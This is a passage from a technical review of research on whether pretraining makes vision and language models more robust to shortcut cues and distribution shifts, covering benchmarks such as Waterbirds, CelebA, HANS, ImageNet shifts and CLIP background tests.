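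The choice of optimiser had a larger effect. The figures in the table come from models trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers. When Tsoy and Konstantinov instead trained the randomly initialised DeiT-Ti on CelebA using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the cue raised its error only from 8.8% to 14.9%. Its error on the biased data was lower than that of the pretrained model in the table, even though its error without the cue was higher.

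The digits in CIFAR-10 show that the strength of the cue matters too. A strong digit raised the error of the pretrained DeiT-Ti by 14 points and that of the randomly initialised one by 45. A faint digit raised their errors by 5 and 7 points. The randomly initialised transformer may have had trouble detecting the faint digit, as it did recognising the animals and vehicles. The same faint digit raised the error of a randomly initialised ResNet-18, which is better at both, by 28 points. A weak model can therefore appear resistant to a shortcut because it has not learned the cue either.

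This also complicates Suhail and Sethi's finding that vision transformers rely on planted cues more than convolutional networks do. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained models from random weights, the faint digit reduced DeiT-Ti's accuracy far less than ResNet-18's, while the strong digit reduced it slightly more.

A network that lacks the core feature may also use cues other than the background. *ModelDiff* (2022), which presents a method for finding features that one set of models uses and another does not, identified such a cue in Waterbirds. Its ResNet-50 models averaged 89.1% accuracy with pretraining and 63.9% without. Adding a yellow patch to a picture raised the probability of "landbird" by about 9 points in the randomly initialised networks and lowered it by about 2 in the pretrained ones. Many yellow birds in the dataset are landbirds, so colour is a crude substitute for recognising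 the species. Worst-group accuracy would not identify this cue because its groups divide the images by background.

### Fewer counterexamples

Tsoy and Konstantinov also used a milder bias, altering 15 of every 16 images. For Waterbirds this leaves roughly 190 counterexamples, images whose background contradicts the label, compared with about 23 under the stronger bias. A pretrained ResNet-18 had an error of 18.2% with the 23 counterexamples, while a randomly initialised one had an error of 26.9% even with the 190. For VGG-11 the errors were almost equal, at 25.3% for the pretrained network with 23 and 25.0% for the randomly initialised one with 190. In these networks, pretraining reduced error at least about as much as having eight times as many counterexamples.

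Pretrained networks still need training examples that contradict the shortcut. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed these minority groups from the training data, the worst-group accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-50 fell from 74.9% to 31.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 21.7% on CelebA. The randomly initialised network, trained on the full data, scored 6.9% on Waterbirds and 39.8% on CelebA. The pretrained network without minority groups was therefore more accurate than it on Waterbirds but less accurate on CelebA.

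Ghosal and colleagues instead shrank the whole Waterbirds training set, keeping the proportions of the groups the same. At a tenth of its original size, the set had only five waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy fell from 82.5% to 60.6% for DeiT-III Base and from 80.5% to 52.2% for BiT R50x3. Not all of this decline comes from the missing counterexamples, because the networks also saw fewer birds on their usual backgrounds. In a separate test, they removed 90% of the waterbirds on land and left the other groups unchanged. The smallest BiT dropped to near-random accuracy on its worst group, while a small ViT declined less.

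Fine-tuning time matters here, as it did for BERT on HANS. The small ViT's average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 passes through the full dataset, but its accuracy on the rare groups kept rising until about the 50th pass.

### Newer pretrained models

Recent results weaken the rule that larger pretrained models are more robust. *$A^2$* (2026) compares sizes of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels, on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures in which each breed's usual setting changes between training and testing. On two hard versions, the small model (21 million weights) scored 80.2% and 68.4%. The giant model (1.1 billion weights) scored 72.6% and 61.4%, only slightly above the 71.3% and 58.7% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

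The giant model's features may still be good, since these scores also depend on how the final classifier weights them. Refitting the last layer with group labels raised the small model's scores to 86.1% and 73.4%. With the same method, a medium-sized model with 86 million weights did better, reaching 90.1% and 84.9%.

Some methods now do not need counterexamples to the background cue. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a way to remove sensitivity to the background from the representation of a model like CLIP, which was pretrained on images and captions. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was nearly the same whether 95% or 100% of the training birds appeared on their usual background. The test used a convolutional version of CLIP, and results on vehicle photographs were similar for SigLIP 2, a vision transformer. Ordinary fine-tuning does not protect against the background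 cue in this way, as the drop in Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 shows. But a pretrained representation can evidently keep the bird and the background separate enough for a method to remove the background and use the bird.

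## Comparing many models across distribution shifts

Waterbirds and HANS each test one cue in one dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked for a rule that holds across datasets. They measured effective robustness, which excludes any gain that a model trained from scratch would also get from higher ordinary accuracy. Their rule of thumb, published in a journal version in 2025, is that pretraining helps with new kinds of input but not with biases in the training data. Shortcuts are biases of this type, so pretraining should offer little protection against them. Yet Tu and colleagues had found that pretraining helps as long as the training data contain some counterexamples.

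### New proportions and new kinds of input

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is later used on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if every input in the new data could reasonably have come from the training distribution. In their example, 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the new photographs reverse these proportions. This shift is in-support because the training set already had some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A shift is out-of-support if the new data include inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, such as night photographs when all the training photographs show daytime scenes.

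The Waterbirds test is in-support because the training set includes 56 waterbirds on land. Deleting those 56 images would make the same test out-of-support. The definition therefore puts a shift with a few counterexamples in the training set in a different category from one with none, although the difference may have little effect on a model.

### What training does to the starting weights

Cohen-Wang and colleagues derive their rule from logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights w that minimises

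L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y w·x))

over training inputs x with labels y of +1 or −1. They assume that the inputs lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are weights, which means that some combinations of features never vary in the training data. They also assume that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then converges to

ŵ = w* + P w₀.

Here w₀ is the starting weights, random or pretrained, and P w₀ is their component orthogonal to every training input. w* is the unique minimiser of the loss within the subspace, and it depends only on the training data.

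The proof uses the fact that each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so it cannot change any component of the weights perpendicular to all of those inputs. Within the subspace spanned by the training inputs, the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any initialisation. Pretraining can therefore change the final model's output only on inputs outside this subspace.

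The two-feature model's weights split in the same way, although it uses squared loss. Without counterexamples, every input is a multiple of (1, 3). Training from (0.8, 0) ended at (0.82, 0.06), which is the sum of (0.1, 0.3), set by the data, and (0.72, −0.24), left over from the starting weights. A counterexample is a multiple of (1, −3), which is outside the subspace spanned by those inputs, so the leftover part affects the answer. Adding even a few counterexamples to the training data makes the inputs span the whole plane, and the final weights then no longer depend on the starting weights.

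The result holds only once training has converged. Convergence is slow when counterexamples are rare, as in the two-feature model, so if training stops early, a model can keep the benefit of pretraining even under an in-support shift.

The theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum, which rules out data that the classifier can separate perfectly. On such data, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the part of the initial weights that training leaves unchanged becomes negligible in comparison. If the two-feature model were trained with logistic loss and no counterexamples, it would eventually get counterexamples wrong whatever its initial weights. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, and their internal features change during training, so the theorem motivates the rule for networks but does not prove it. The theorem only identifies where the initial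 weights can make a difference, and does not imply that pretrained weights are a good starting point.

### Real and artificial shifts of ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest pretrained model had 1 billion weights and was pretrained on 2 billion image-caption pairs. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, no pretrained model had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, some had far more.

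These datasets differ from ImageNet in several ways at once, so the researchers also made four artificial shifts. For two of these shifts, they tinted images by mixing 25% of a single colour into every pixel.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tint as a cue | Half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | All have a random colour | In-support | Close to zero |
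| Class frequencies | 500 classes are four times as common as the other 500 | The frequencies are reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
| New tint | No tint | All have a random colour | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

All the models were ViT-B/32 vision transformers. One started from random weights and trained for up to 100 passes through the data, and its accuracy between passes 50 and 85 was the baseline. The others started from CLIP or AugReg, another pretrained transformer, and trained for 8 passes. Neither fitting the last layer before the rest of the network nor starting CLIP with a classifier built from the class names helped with the tint cue.

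This is the most direct comparison of pretrained and randomly initialised transformers on a planted image cue, but counterexamples to the cue were common. Half the training images had a random tint (about 640,000 if the researchers used all of ImageNet), so a model trained from scratch had plenty of evidence that colour is unreliable. When the researchers varied the strength of the cue, effective robustness stayed near zero until 90% of the images had their class's colour, and then rose. They suggest that a shift with so few exceptions is close to out-of-support, and that pretrained models may extrapolate better from the few randomly tinted images, although there would still have been about 128,000 of them.

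CLIP also kept substantial effective robustness to the tint cue when it was fine-tuned with a low learning rate or for few passes, but it was generally less accurate on both ordinary and shifted images. The near-zero result applies to models tuned for the best accuracy on ordinary images, which is how most people would tune them.

To test the rule on natural shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in each of three shifted datasets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions. They counted a picture as out-of-support if the classifier's output implied that it was more than five times as likely to occur in the shifted dataset as in ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support pictures than on the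 rest. Part of the difference arose because the out-of-support pictures were harder, but most pretrained models' advantage on them remained large on average after the researchers matched the two groups for difficulty.

The in-support results are less precise because only 162 of the 50,889 sketches fell into that group, which gives a single model's accuracy a margin of error of up to about 8 points. In ImageNet-V2, the method classed 8,080 of the 10,000 pictures as out-of-support, although they look much like the others, and pretraining hardly helped on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think models fail on ImageNet-V2 mainly because its pictures are harder, so better extrapolation would help little.

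Test images that are new relative to the fine-tuning data may still resemble the pretraining data. CLIP was pretrained on web images, which probably included many drawings, so its success on sketches may be partly due to familiarity. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) supports this explanation. It controlled for accuracy on several ordinary test sets instead of ImageNet alone, and found that CLIP without fine-tuning had no effective robustness left.

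### Sixty-four photographs

If pretraining prepares a model for new kinds of input, the fine-tuning data may only need to be free of the cue, not varied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, keeping only the edits to the hair. In the resulting 64 images, the two classes differed almost only in hair colour.

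A CLIP transformer fine-tuned on the full CelebA training set had little effective robustness over models trained from scratch. When fine-tuned instead on 64 edited images of women, the same transformer had high average accuracy and was much more robust, as measured by worst-group accuracy. Models trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but they needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy, and they generalised less well to men, who were missing from the edited set. Unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, but less well than the edited ones.

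The model had help beyond the 64 images. CLIP started as a classifier built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it could already do part of the task. The researchers also chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 such datasets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. Still, the experiment shows that a large biased dataset can be worse than a tiny balanced one when the model already has good features.

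Pretraining and bias removal can also work together. In FMoW, the satellite image dataset, the test images are from later years than the training images, and accuracy varies by region. Starting from CLIP gave a convolutional network some effective robustness on its worst region, as did refitting the last layer on balanced data, and doing both gave the most. The two methods corrected few of the same images, which suggests that they fix different kinds of errors.

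### How both findings can be true

Tu and colleagues reported accuracy on the stress test, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues subtracted the part of it that ordinary accuracy predicts. This subtraction can remove the benefit that Tu and colleagues describe. Suppose that a model trained from scratch has an error of 10/√n on any type of example it has seen n times, and that a pretrained model needs only a quarter as many examples of every type to reach the same error.

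| Model | Ordinary examples | Counterexamples | Accuracy where the cue is right | Accuracy where the cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 10,000 | 400 | 90% | 50% |
| From scratch, four times the data | 40,000 | 1,600 | 95% | 75% |
| Pretrained | 10,000 | 400 | 95% | 75% |

Pretraining raises accuracy on the counterexamples by 25 points, because the model learns more from each one. But a model trained from scratch on four times the data has the same accuracy both in distribution and on the counterexamples. The pretrained model is therefore on the line through the models trained from scratch, and its effective robustness is zero. It is still the better choice when the dataset is fixed.

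It is unclear how much of BERT's gain on HANS this explains, because neither of Tu and colleagues' baselines without transformer pretraining came close to BERT's accuracy on MNLI. The whole gain would count as effective robustness if models trained from scratch still scored about 50% on HANS when they matched BERT on MNLI, but less of it would if they began to learn from the counterexamples before reaching that accuracy.

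The experiments also differ in the share of counterexamples in the data, which was half in the main tint experiment and 0.2% in MNLI. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare Tu and colleagues' result to their own exception at 90%, where pretraining helped a model extrapolate from a few counterexamples.

Training time is a third difference. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports, as Tu and colleagues do, that fine-tuning BERT for longer, beyond 10 passes instead of the usual 3, significantly improves its HANS score. The theorem describes models that have finished learning from the counterexamples. Tu and colleagues' randomly initialised BERT probably hadn't finished after 20 passes at a low learning rate, so it might have caught up later.

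### What remains in conflict

The two groups use "extrapolation" for different things, and they also disagree about whether pretraining helps when the training data contain no counterexamples. Removing all the counterexamples makes HANS an out-of-support test, and according to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule, pretraining can help on such tests. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, however, most pretrained models fell to near 50% accuracy without counterexamples.

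The theorem allows for this, since initial weights that carry no information about the core feature cannot help. Izmailov and colleagues found that BERT's pretrained weights were barely useful for entailment before fine-tuning. By contrast, mT5's pretraining data contained the relevant sentence structures millions of times, and the model formed questions correctly after fine-tuning on data that never contradicted the simpler rule. Pretraining thus seems to help when the fine-tuning data lack counterexamples, if it has already made the core feature easy to use. The distinction between in-support and out-of-support shifts does not include this condition.

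The exception for rare counterexamples also weakens the rule of thumb. If 10% is rare enough for pretraining to help, most of the standard shortcut benchmarks fall under the exception. CelebA does not fit the exception well, since blond men are under 1% of the training images and CLIP still gained little. The number of counterexamples may matter more than their share. CelebA has about 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land, which may be enough for a network trained from scratch to learn a feature as simple as hair colour.

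*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides the best comparison of language models at equal ordinary accuracy. It fine-tuned each model on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results. Among RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, those pretrained on more text needed fewer labelled examples. At equal ordinary accuracy, they were also more robust on average in natural language inference and sentiment analysis, but not in question answering. The inference average combines HANS with medical sentence pairs and other new material, so it does not separate the effect of shortcuts from that of new kinds of input.

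Larger BERT models were more robust only in sentiment analysis, with one exception. When models were fine-tuned on single sentences and tested on whole film reviews, the larger ones had lower effective robustness. Accuracy on single sentences rose with model size, but accuracy on the reviews did not. A change in length is an out-of-support shift, so a larger pretrained model does not necessarily extrapolate better.

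*On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) includes a randomly initialised model, and its results on two tasks point in opposite directions. On QQP, pretraining on English raised the ordinary score from 77.6 to 84.6, but the PAWS-QQP score fell from 43.9 to 43.0, much as Tu and colleagues had found. In the other task, QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The scores on QNLI and an adversarial version of it were as follows.

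| Pretraining | QNLI | Adversarial QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 0.1 |
| Artificial nested parentheses | 79.4 | 1.0 |
| English | 84.5 | 64.8 |

Pretraining on English instead of parentheses raised accuracy by 5 points on the ordinary test and 64 points on the adversarial one. The gain in ordinary accuracy can hardly explain the much larger adversarial gain. Whether this result breaks the rule of thumb depends on how many QNLI training examples contradict the shortcut. If almost none do, the adversarial test is out-of-support, and pretraining can help without breaking the rule.

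Larger surveys don't settle whether pretraining improves robustness, because they lack models trained from scratch. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and on 15 other datasets. Fully fine-tuned models followed the same line relating accuracy on SQuAD to accuracy on the other datasets, whatever their architecture and with little effect of size. But all of them were pretrained, so pretraining could have raised the entire line.

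Effective robustness can mislead when labels are noisy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits, with colour as the cue and some labels wrong. Among models that fitted the wrong labels too, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted data. On satellite images with noisy labels, stopping training early restored the usual positive relationship. A correction based on that relationship would be wrong for models that have fitted wrong labels. Large datasets such as MNLI contain some wrong labels.

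### Which pretraining data help

Where pretraining does improve effective robustness, the amount of data seems to matter more than its subject. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained convolutional networks on many image collections, then fine-tuned each network to recognise 182 species in iWildCam, a set of 129,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The shifted test used photographs from cameras in new places. A network that associated a species with a camera's background would do badly on this test, but the new backgrounds also make the test out-of-support.

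Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, already made the networks much more robust than training from scratch, while pretraining on 5,000 made no difference. From these sizes up to the full collections, robustness increased with the number of images. Detailed labels helped somewhat, but merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 reduced robustness only slightly, and pretraining with just 5 very broad classes still gave much more robustness than no pretraining.

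The content of the pretraining images had little effect on robustness. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's inanimate objects were as robust as those pretrained only on its animals, although the task was to recognise animals. With the total number of images fixed, it made no difference whether they came from more classes or from more varied members of each class. Images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, worked as well as photographs when there were 150,000 of them, and slightly less well at 1 million. Pictures of fractals helped much less, but still more than no pretraining.

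This makes it unlikely that the networks benefited from learning the core feature during pretraining, as they may have on Waterbirds. General visual features seem to be enough for iWildCam. Beyond some point, more pretraining data also stopped improving effective robustness. CLIP models pretrained on up to 400 million images had the same effective robustness as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million, though some of them were more accurate.

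Ramanujan and colleagues could not explain why iWildCam benefits from pretraining when other datasets don't. They name FMoW as a dataset where pretrained models do not follow a separate line. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did find some benefit on FMoW, but they looked at the worst region, which may account for the difference.

Later evidence on the quantity of pretraining data is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma et al., 2025) found that larger models and larger pretraining datasets improve accuracy on shifted data. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (2024) found that a large pretraining dataset does not always make a model robust after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on a narrower dataset can reduce the model's robustness.

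## What fine-tuning keeps from pretraining

Most of the comparisons so far are of models that have finished training. Researchers have also tested models during fine-tuning, starting from weights that either resist a shortcut or already rely on one. In both cases the starting weights can lose their influence, sometimes within one pass through the new data.

### Robustness that peaks and disappears

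Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They trained six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, starting from both ImageNet weights and random weights, and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. They also fine-tuned networks on ImageNet that had been pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images, and tested them on several shifted versions of ImageNet.

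The pretrained networks' effective robustness peaked partway through fine-tuning and had disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 by the end. The randomly initialised networks never had significant effective robustness. When its effective robustness peaked, the best pretrained network correctly classified 237 of the roughly 2,400 ImageNet pictures that every standard model got wrong, though the researchers could see no pattern in these pictures.

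A network's effective robustness can fall while its accuracy improves on both ordinary and shifted data. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 predicts a shifted accuracy of 79.5% for a network with 90% ordinary accuracy, and 87.8% for one with 95%. Suppose a pretrained network is two points above the line when it reaches 90% ordinary accuracy and exactly on it at 95%. Its effective robustness has dropped from two points to zero, but its shifted accuracy has risen from 81.5% to 87.8%. Both kinds of accuracy also kept rising in the experiments while effective robustness fell. Stopping fine-tuning early would therefore preserve the advantage over models trained from scratch, but leave the network less accurate.

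At least part of the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning must come from how the new output layer uses the pretrained features. Effective robustness rose and fell in much the same way when only the last layer was trainable and the features could not change. When a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept this accuracy at 63% but did not help the network retain more effective robustness.

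Some effective robustness remained at the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. This agrees with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb that pretraining helps with new kinds of input. But none of these test sets isolates a shortcut, and nearly all the networks were convolutional. The one transformer, a CLIP model, had high effective robustness when it chose between class names without fine-tuning, and almost none after the researchers fitted a linear classifier to its features on ImageNet.

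### Biased training after unbiased training

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how early training affects later reliance on a known cue. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own texture and blended a texture into every image. In the first stage of training, the share of images whose texture matched their class ranged from 10% (chance level for ten classes) to 100%. In the second stage, the texture strongly predicted the class. The table gives results, in per cent, for images whose texture belongs to a different class, averaged over two convolutional networks and three seeds.

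| Passes through the biased data | Correct, 10% match at first | Followed the texture, 10% match at first | Correct, 75% match at first | Followed the texture, 75% match at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 74.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 82.7 | 0.2 | 99.4 |
| 48 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

A single pass removed most of the benefit of the good start. But the starting network was weak. At 30.5% accuracy, it had not learned much about the objects, and its first stage was early training on the same small pictures rather than pretraining on a large collection. A model that already recognised the objects well might keep the benefit for longer.

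Results on an easier task give some support for this. Park and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits with textures. In the first stage of training, the texture matched the digit either a quarter of the time or always. After one pass through biased data, a small attention-based network correctly classified 95.4% of the digits with conflicting textures in the first case and 48.0% in the second. For a small convolutional network, the figures were 63.3% and 3.2%. Digits are easier to recognise than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so these networks had probably learned the core feature better before the biased stage began. One pass is too short to tell whether the benefit would last.

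Freezing a pretrained representation does not prevent the shortcut either. Park and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to raw CIFAR-10 pixels and to the features of six pretrained networks, three of them transformers. Average accuracy on images whose texture conflicted with their class was 56.9% when the texture matched the class at chance level during fitting, 44.9% when it matched in 75% of the images and 11.4% when it always matched. The classifiers could exploit the texture in every representation, but they kept most of their accuracy when the texture did not match the class in a quarter of the fitting images.

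### Cues that the new data never contain

Pretraining can also leave a model with a shortcut that it would not have learned from the fine-tuning data. To test this, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, and fine-tuned it on other datasets, none of which contained the square. They then added the square to test images that the network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong.

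The square caused more errors in networks pretrained on photographs that included it than in networks pretrained on unaltered photographs, whatever the fine-tuning dataset. The effect was strong when only the last layer was trainable and weaker when the whole network was. It appeared even when few of the dog photographs used in pretraining had the square, and it did not grow consistently as more of them did. Other architectures kept less of the association with the square than ResNet-18 when all their layers were trainable.

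Salman and colleagues explain the persistence with the same linear argument that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use for new kinds of input: training leaves the weights unchanged in directions that the training inputs lack. The argument applies to harmful features as well as useful ones.

Natural cues had the same effect. An ImageNet model tends to predict "chain-link fence" when a picture contains a chain-like pattern. CIFAR-10 has no such class, but when the researchers laid the pattern over CIFAR-10 pictures, a fine-tuned network's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch hardly reacted. This matters for experiments with a rare cue, because a pretrained model may respond to a cue that is absent from its task data.

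Fine-tuning on examples that contradict a cue can remove the model's reliance on it. Salman and colleagues placed the yellow square on fine-tuning images at random, so that it no longer predicted any class. This eliminated the bias when they trained the whole network, but only reduced it when they trained just the last layer.

### How much new data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how many examples a network needs to lose an inherited bias. They pretrained a ResNet-50 to recognise gender in CelebA photographs, then fine-tuned all its layers to recognise other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. For comparison, they used networks pretrained on less gendered tasks, such as recognising hats, and a network initialised with random weights. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the rate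 of false positives, which are faces that the network wrongly labels as having the attribute.

With 1,024 fine-tuning images, starting from the gendered pretrained network increased bias for only four of eleven attributes. The starting network mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender and harder to learn than gender. The choice of pretrained network stopped making a difference at about 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

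The randomly initialised network was less biased than the pretrained ones on small datasets, but also much less accurate. With the full 130,000 images, all the networks reached about the same accuracy and bias. The randomly initialised network may therefore have been less biased on small datasets because it had learned neither feature well, as with the randomly initialised transformer that seemed to resist a faint digit on CIFAR-10.

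Changing the mix of images was more efficient than adding more of the same. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a network pretrained without labels had a false-positive rate 46 points higher for men than for women. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the women's share to 30% and kept the number of images at 1,024, the difference fell to 27 points. The network still ranked faces with the attribute above faces without it equally well (AUC 0.88). At 40%, the difference fell to 5 points and the AUC to 0.85. Giving more weight to the exceptions already in the dataset also helped, though less.

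These results look more hopeful than those of Salman and colleagues. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that frozen layers explain the difference, but that cannot be the full explanation. Salman and colleagues also pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 photographs with equal numbers of old and young men and women. Even when they fine-tuned every layer, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one with balanced pretraining.

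The difference between the pretraining tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Salman and colleagues' network had already learned to use gender to predict age and was fine-tuned to predict age again, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognise gender but had not yet linked it to earrings or eye bags. Wang and Russakovsky also searched for the best learning rate and weight penalty, which could affect how far the network moves from its starting weights. The scale of the weights also matters in Anguita and colleagues' theory of fine-tuning, where it determines how much influence pretraining keeps.

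### Backgrounds in CLIP

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by choosing the class name that best fits the picture, so any shortcut it uses when doing this must come from pretraining. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test of whether CLIP relies on the backgrounds of animal photographs. It contains about 13,000 pictures of 45 kinds of animal, divided by background into an easy group and a hard group. One CLIP transformer recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

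Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. OpenAI's CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/16 transformer was 16.5 points less accurate there than on the easy group, while the same architecture trained on ImageNet was 10.0 points less accurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds, but the two transformers also differ in accuracy on the easy group. The table therefore pairs models with similar easy-group accuracy. Scores are in per cent.

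| Model | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI data | 73.1 | 56.6 |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI data | 85.4 | 70.3 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp data | 89.3 | 79.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 |

In these pairs, CLIP's disadvantage on the hard group ranged from zero to about 5 points. Larger CLIP models had smaller drops, as did models pretrained on carefully filtered data such as DataComp. More pretraining data of the same quality did not reliably reduce the drop.

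The way Wang and colleagues chose the photographs is a bigger problem. They tested one CLIP model on each animal against different backgrounds and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points. For each animal, the photographs with the model's best background became the easy group, and those with its worst became the hard group. Anything else that made one group harder for that model, such as distance or pose, would therefore look like an effect of the background.

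Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. CLIP's drop between the groups shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it had a cause other than the background. With a version of CLIP that can focus on part of an image without deleting the rest, the drop shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2. The method uses the true label to find the animal among the objects in the picture, but the remaining drop on grey backgrounds was almost the same without the label, at 8.8.

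Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, instead hid parts of each picture from CLIP to see which ones its answer depended on. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard group, but the share they attributed to the background was similar, at 6.2% and 7.3%. By this count, the background explains less than 1.5 points of the 14.5-point difference. Most mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The count may be too low, since the background could decide which of two similar animals CLIP picks even when the answer depends mainly on the animal.

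CLIP relies on backgrounds even in tests whose images were not chosen because it misclassified them. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of the same birds on land. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 new settings, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others, though the editor may also have altered some of the objects. However, *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP transformers were better than linear classifiers at distinguishing members of a class from pictures that only share a cue with it.

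### Which conditions hold for transformers

The clearest transformer results concern bias in the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, 80% of which had a background colour matched to the object's class. A ViT-B/16 fine-tuned with CLIP's original matching objective was no more robust to new colours than one given ordinary fine-tuning, whether or not the captions mentioned the colour. This conflicts with Mateos Salles's thesis, in which CLIP's objective protected the model against planted visual cues. In Rajaee and colleagues' text experiments, BERT also acquired the word-overlap shortcut mainly during fine-tuning.

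Balancing the data does not always remove a shortcut from a transformer. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on datasets reweighted to weaken the links between individual words and labels. On SNLI and QQP, there was still very strong statistical evidence that the model used such links. Recurrent networks trained from scratch on the same data also showed this bias, so pretraining is unlikely to be its only cause. On QNLI, the recurrent networks showed the bias but RoBERTa-large did not.

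Training time has a similar effect in transformers and convolutional networks, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues' CLIP transformer also kept more of its effective robustness to coloured tints after brief fine-tuning than after longer fine-tuning. There is less evidence on frozen layers. Park and colleagues and Andreassen and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to transformer features, but they did not test whether training every layer removes a planted cue from a transformer. LoRA falls between training only the last layer and training every layer.

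There is little evidence on how much data a transformer needs to lose an inherited bias. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) compares the gender associations in several models' representations before and after fine-tuning. A CLIP ViT-B/32 and a large convolutional network kept the most of their original associations, while a ResNet-18 mostly took on those of the new dataset. Those first two models had also seen the most pretraining data and were the most biased at the start, so CLIP's transformer design may not be why it kept its associations. Wang and Russakovsky's experiment with increasing numbers of images would separate these explanations if someone repeated it with a transformer and a convolutional network pretrained on the same data.

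## Large language models tested as released

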